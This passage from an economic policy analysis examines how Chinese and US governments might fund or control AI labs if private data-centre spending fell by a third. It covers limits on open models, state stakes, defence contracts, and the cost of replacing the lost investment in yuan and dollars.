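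State funding could lead labs to release fewer open models. In July 2026 officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models at meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open model the following week, apparently without close official scrutiny, and Xi praised openness in a speech soon afterwards. But Schneider points out that the benefits of open models are spread widely, while the security services would bear the consequences of a dangerous one. A lab with no other source of money could hardly refuse if officials told it to keep a model closed. It might even earn more, since other companies could no longer host the model at a lower price.

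The state could gain this influence without buying the labs. Liu calls the wider system "control without ownership". Schneider expects tighter regulation, minority state investment and golden shares, tiny stakes with special rights. Four ChinaTalk writers estimated the chance that Beijing would take its strongest model in-house once a Chinese lab matched Mythos. Three put it at 10%, 15% and 20%, and the fourth, Irene Zhang, at 45%. These are guesses about a security decision, but a lab short of money would be easier to absorb.

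Rescues can also keep too many companies alive. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese banks often extend bad loans because writing them off would reduce their profits. In AI this would waste chips as well as money, since a failing lab would keep computing power that a stronger one needed. RAND already criticises the way China distributes AI chips among companies. The government has gentler ways to shrink the industry, though. In March 2026 the NDRC announced plans for a national fund to buy companies, which could let investors in a struggling lab sell their stakes.

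### An American rescue

The US government might also step in. In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing buying stakes in OpenAI and other major labs before they went public, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026). Anthropic has since gone public, so the government would now have to buy existing shares on the market or new ones from the company.

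Defence contracts would be quicker, but they depend on the government's relations with each company. By August the US government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. In a downturn, a company on bad terms with the White House could lose the government business that kept its rivals afloat. American labs would then face a political risk similar to the one Chinese labs already face.

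The US government could not easily sustain the whole American boom through stakes or contracts. If annual US data-centre investment of about $800 billion fell by a third, replacing the lost money would take about $267 billion a year. That is about five times the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and research. As in China, the government could save a few labs for far less than the cost of sustaining construction.

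### If private spending fell by a third

A third of 932 billion yuan is about 311 billion yuan, or $46 billion a year. The state would have to replace at most this much in 2026, because the 932 billion includes spending by state-owned telecom companies. If they accounted for a fifth of it (an illustrative share), private spending would be 746 billion yuan, and the state would have to replace 249 billion.

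The national AI fund would cover an annual gap of 311 billion yuan for ten weeks. The third phase of the Big Fund would cover it for 13 months if Beijing diverted all of that money from chips. The government could afford much more by borrowing. Borrowing 311 billion yuan would raise the deficit from 9.0% to 9.2% of GDP, which Wright's revenue figures imply is about 140 trillion yuan. The sum is only 2% of a year's new bank lending. Rhodium's forecast for 2027 is higher, so the gap that year would be more than 400 billion yuan, and two years of support would cost more than the Big Fund's three phases combined.

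If computing capacity cost as much as at Huawei's Horinger data centre, 311 billion yuan would pay for about 590,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Chinese companies owned in June. That is several times the capacity that Huawei's planned output of its new 950DT chip could provide this year. If the state insisted on Chinese hardware, it would probably have the money before enough chips were available.
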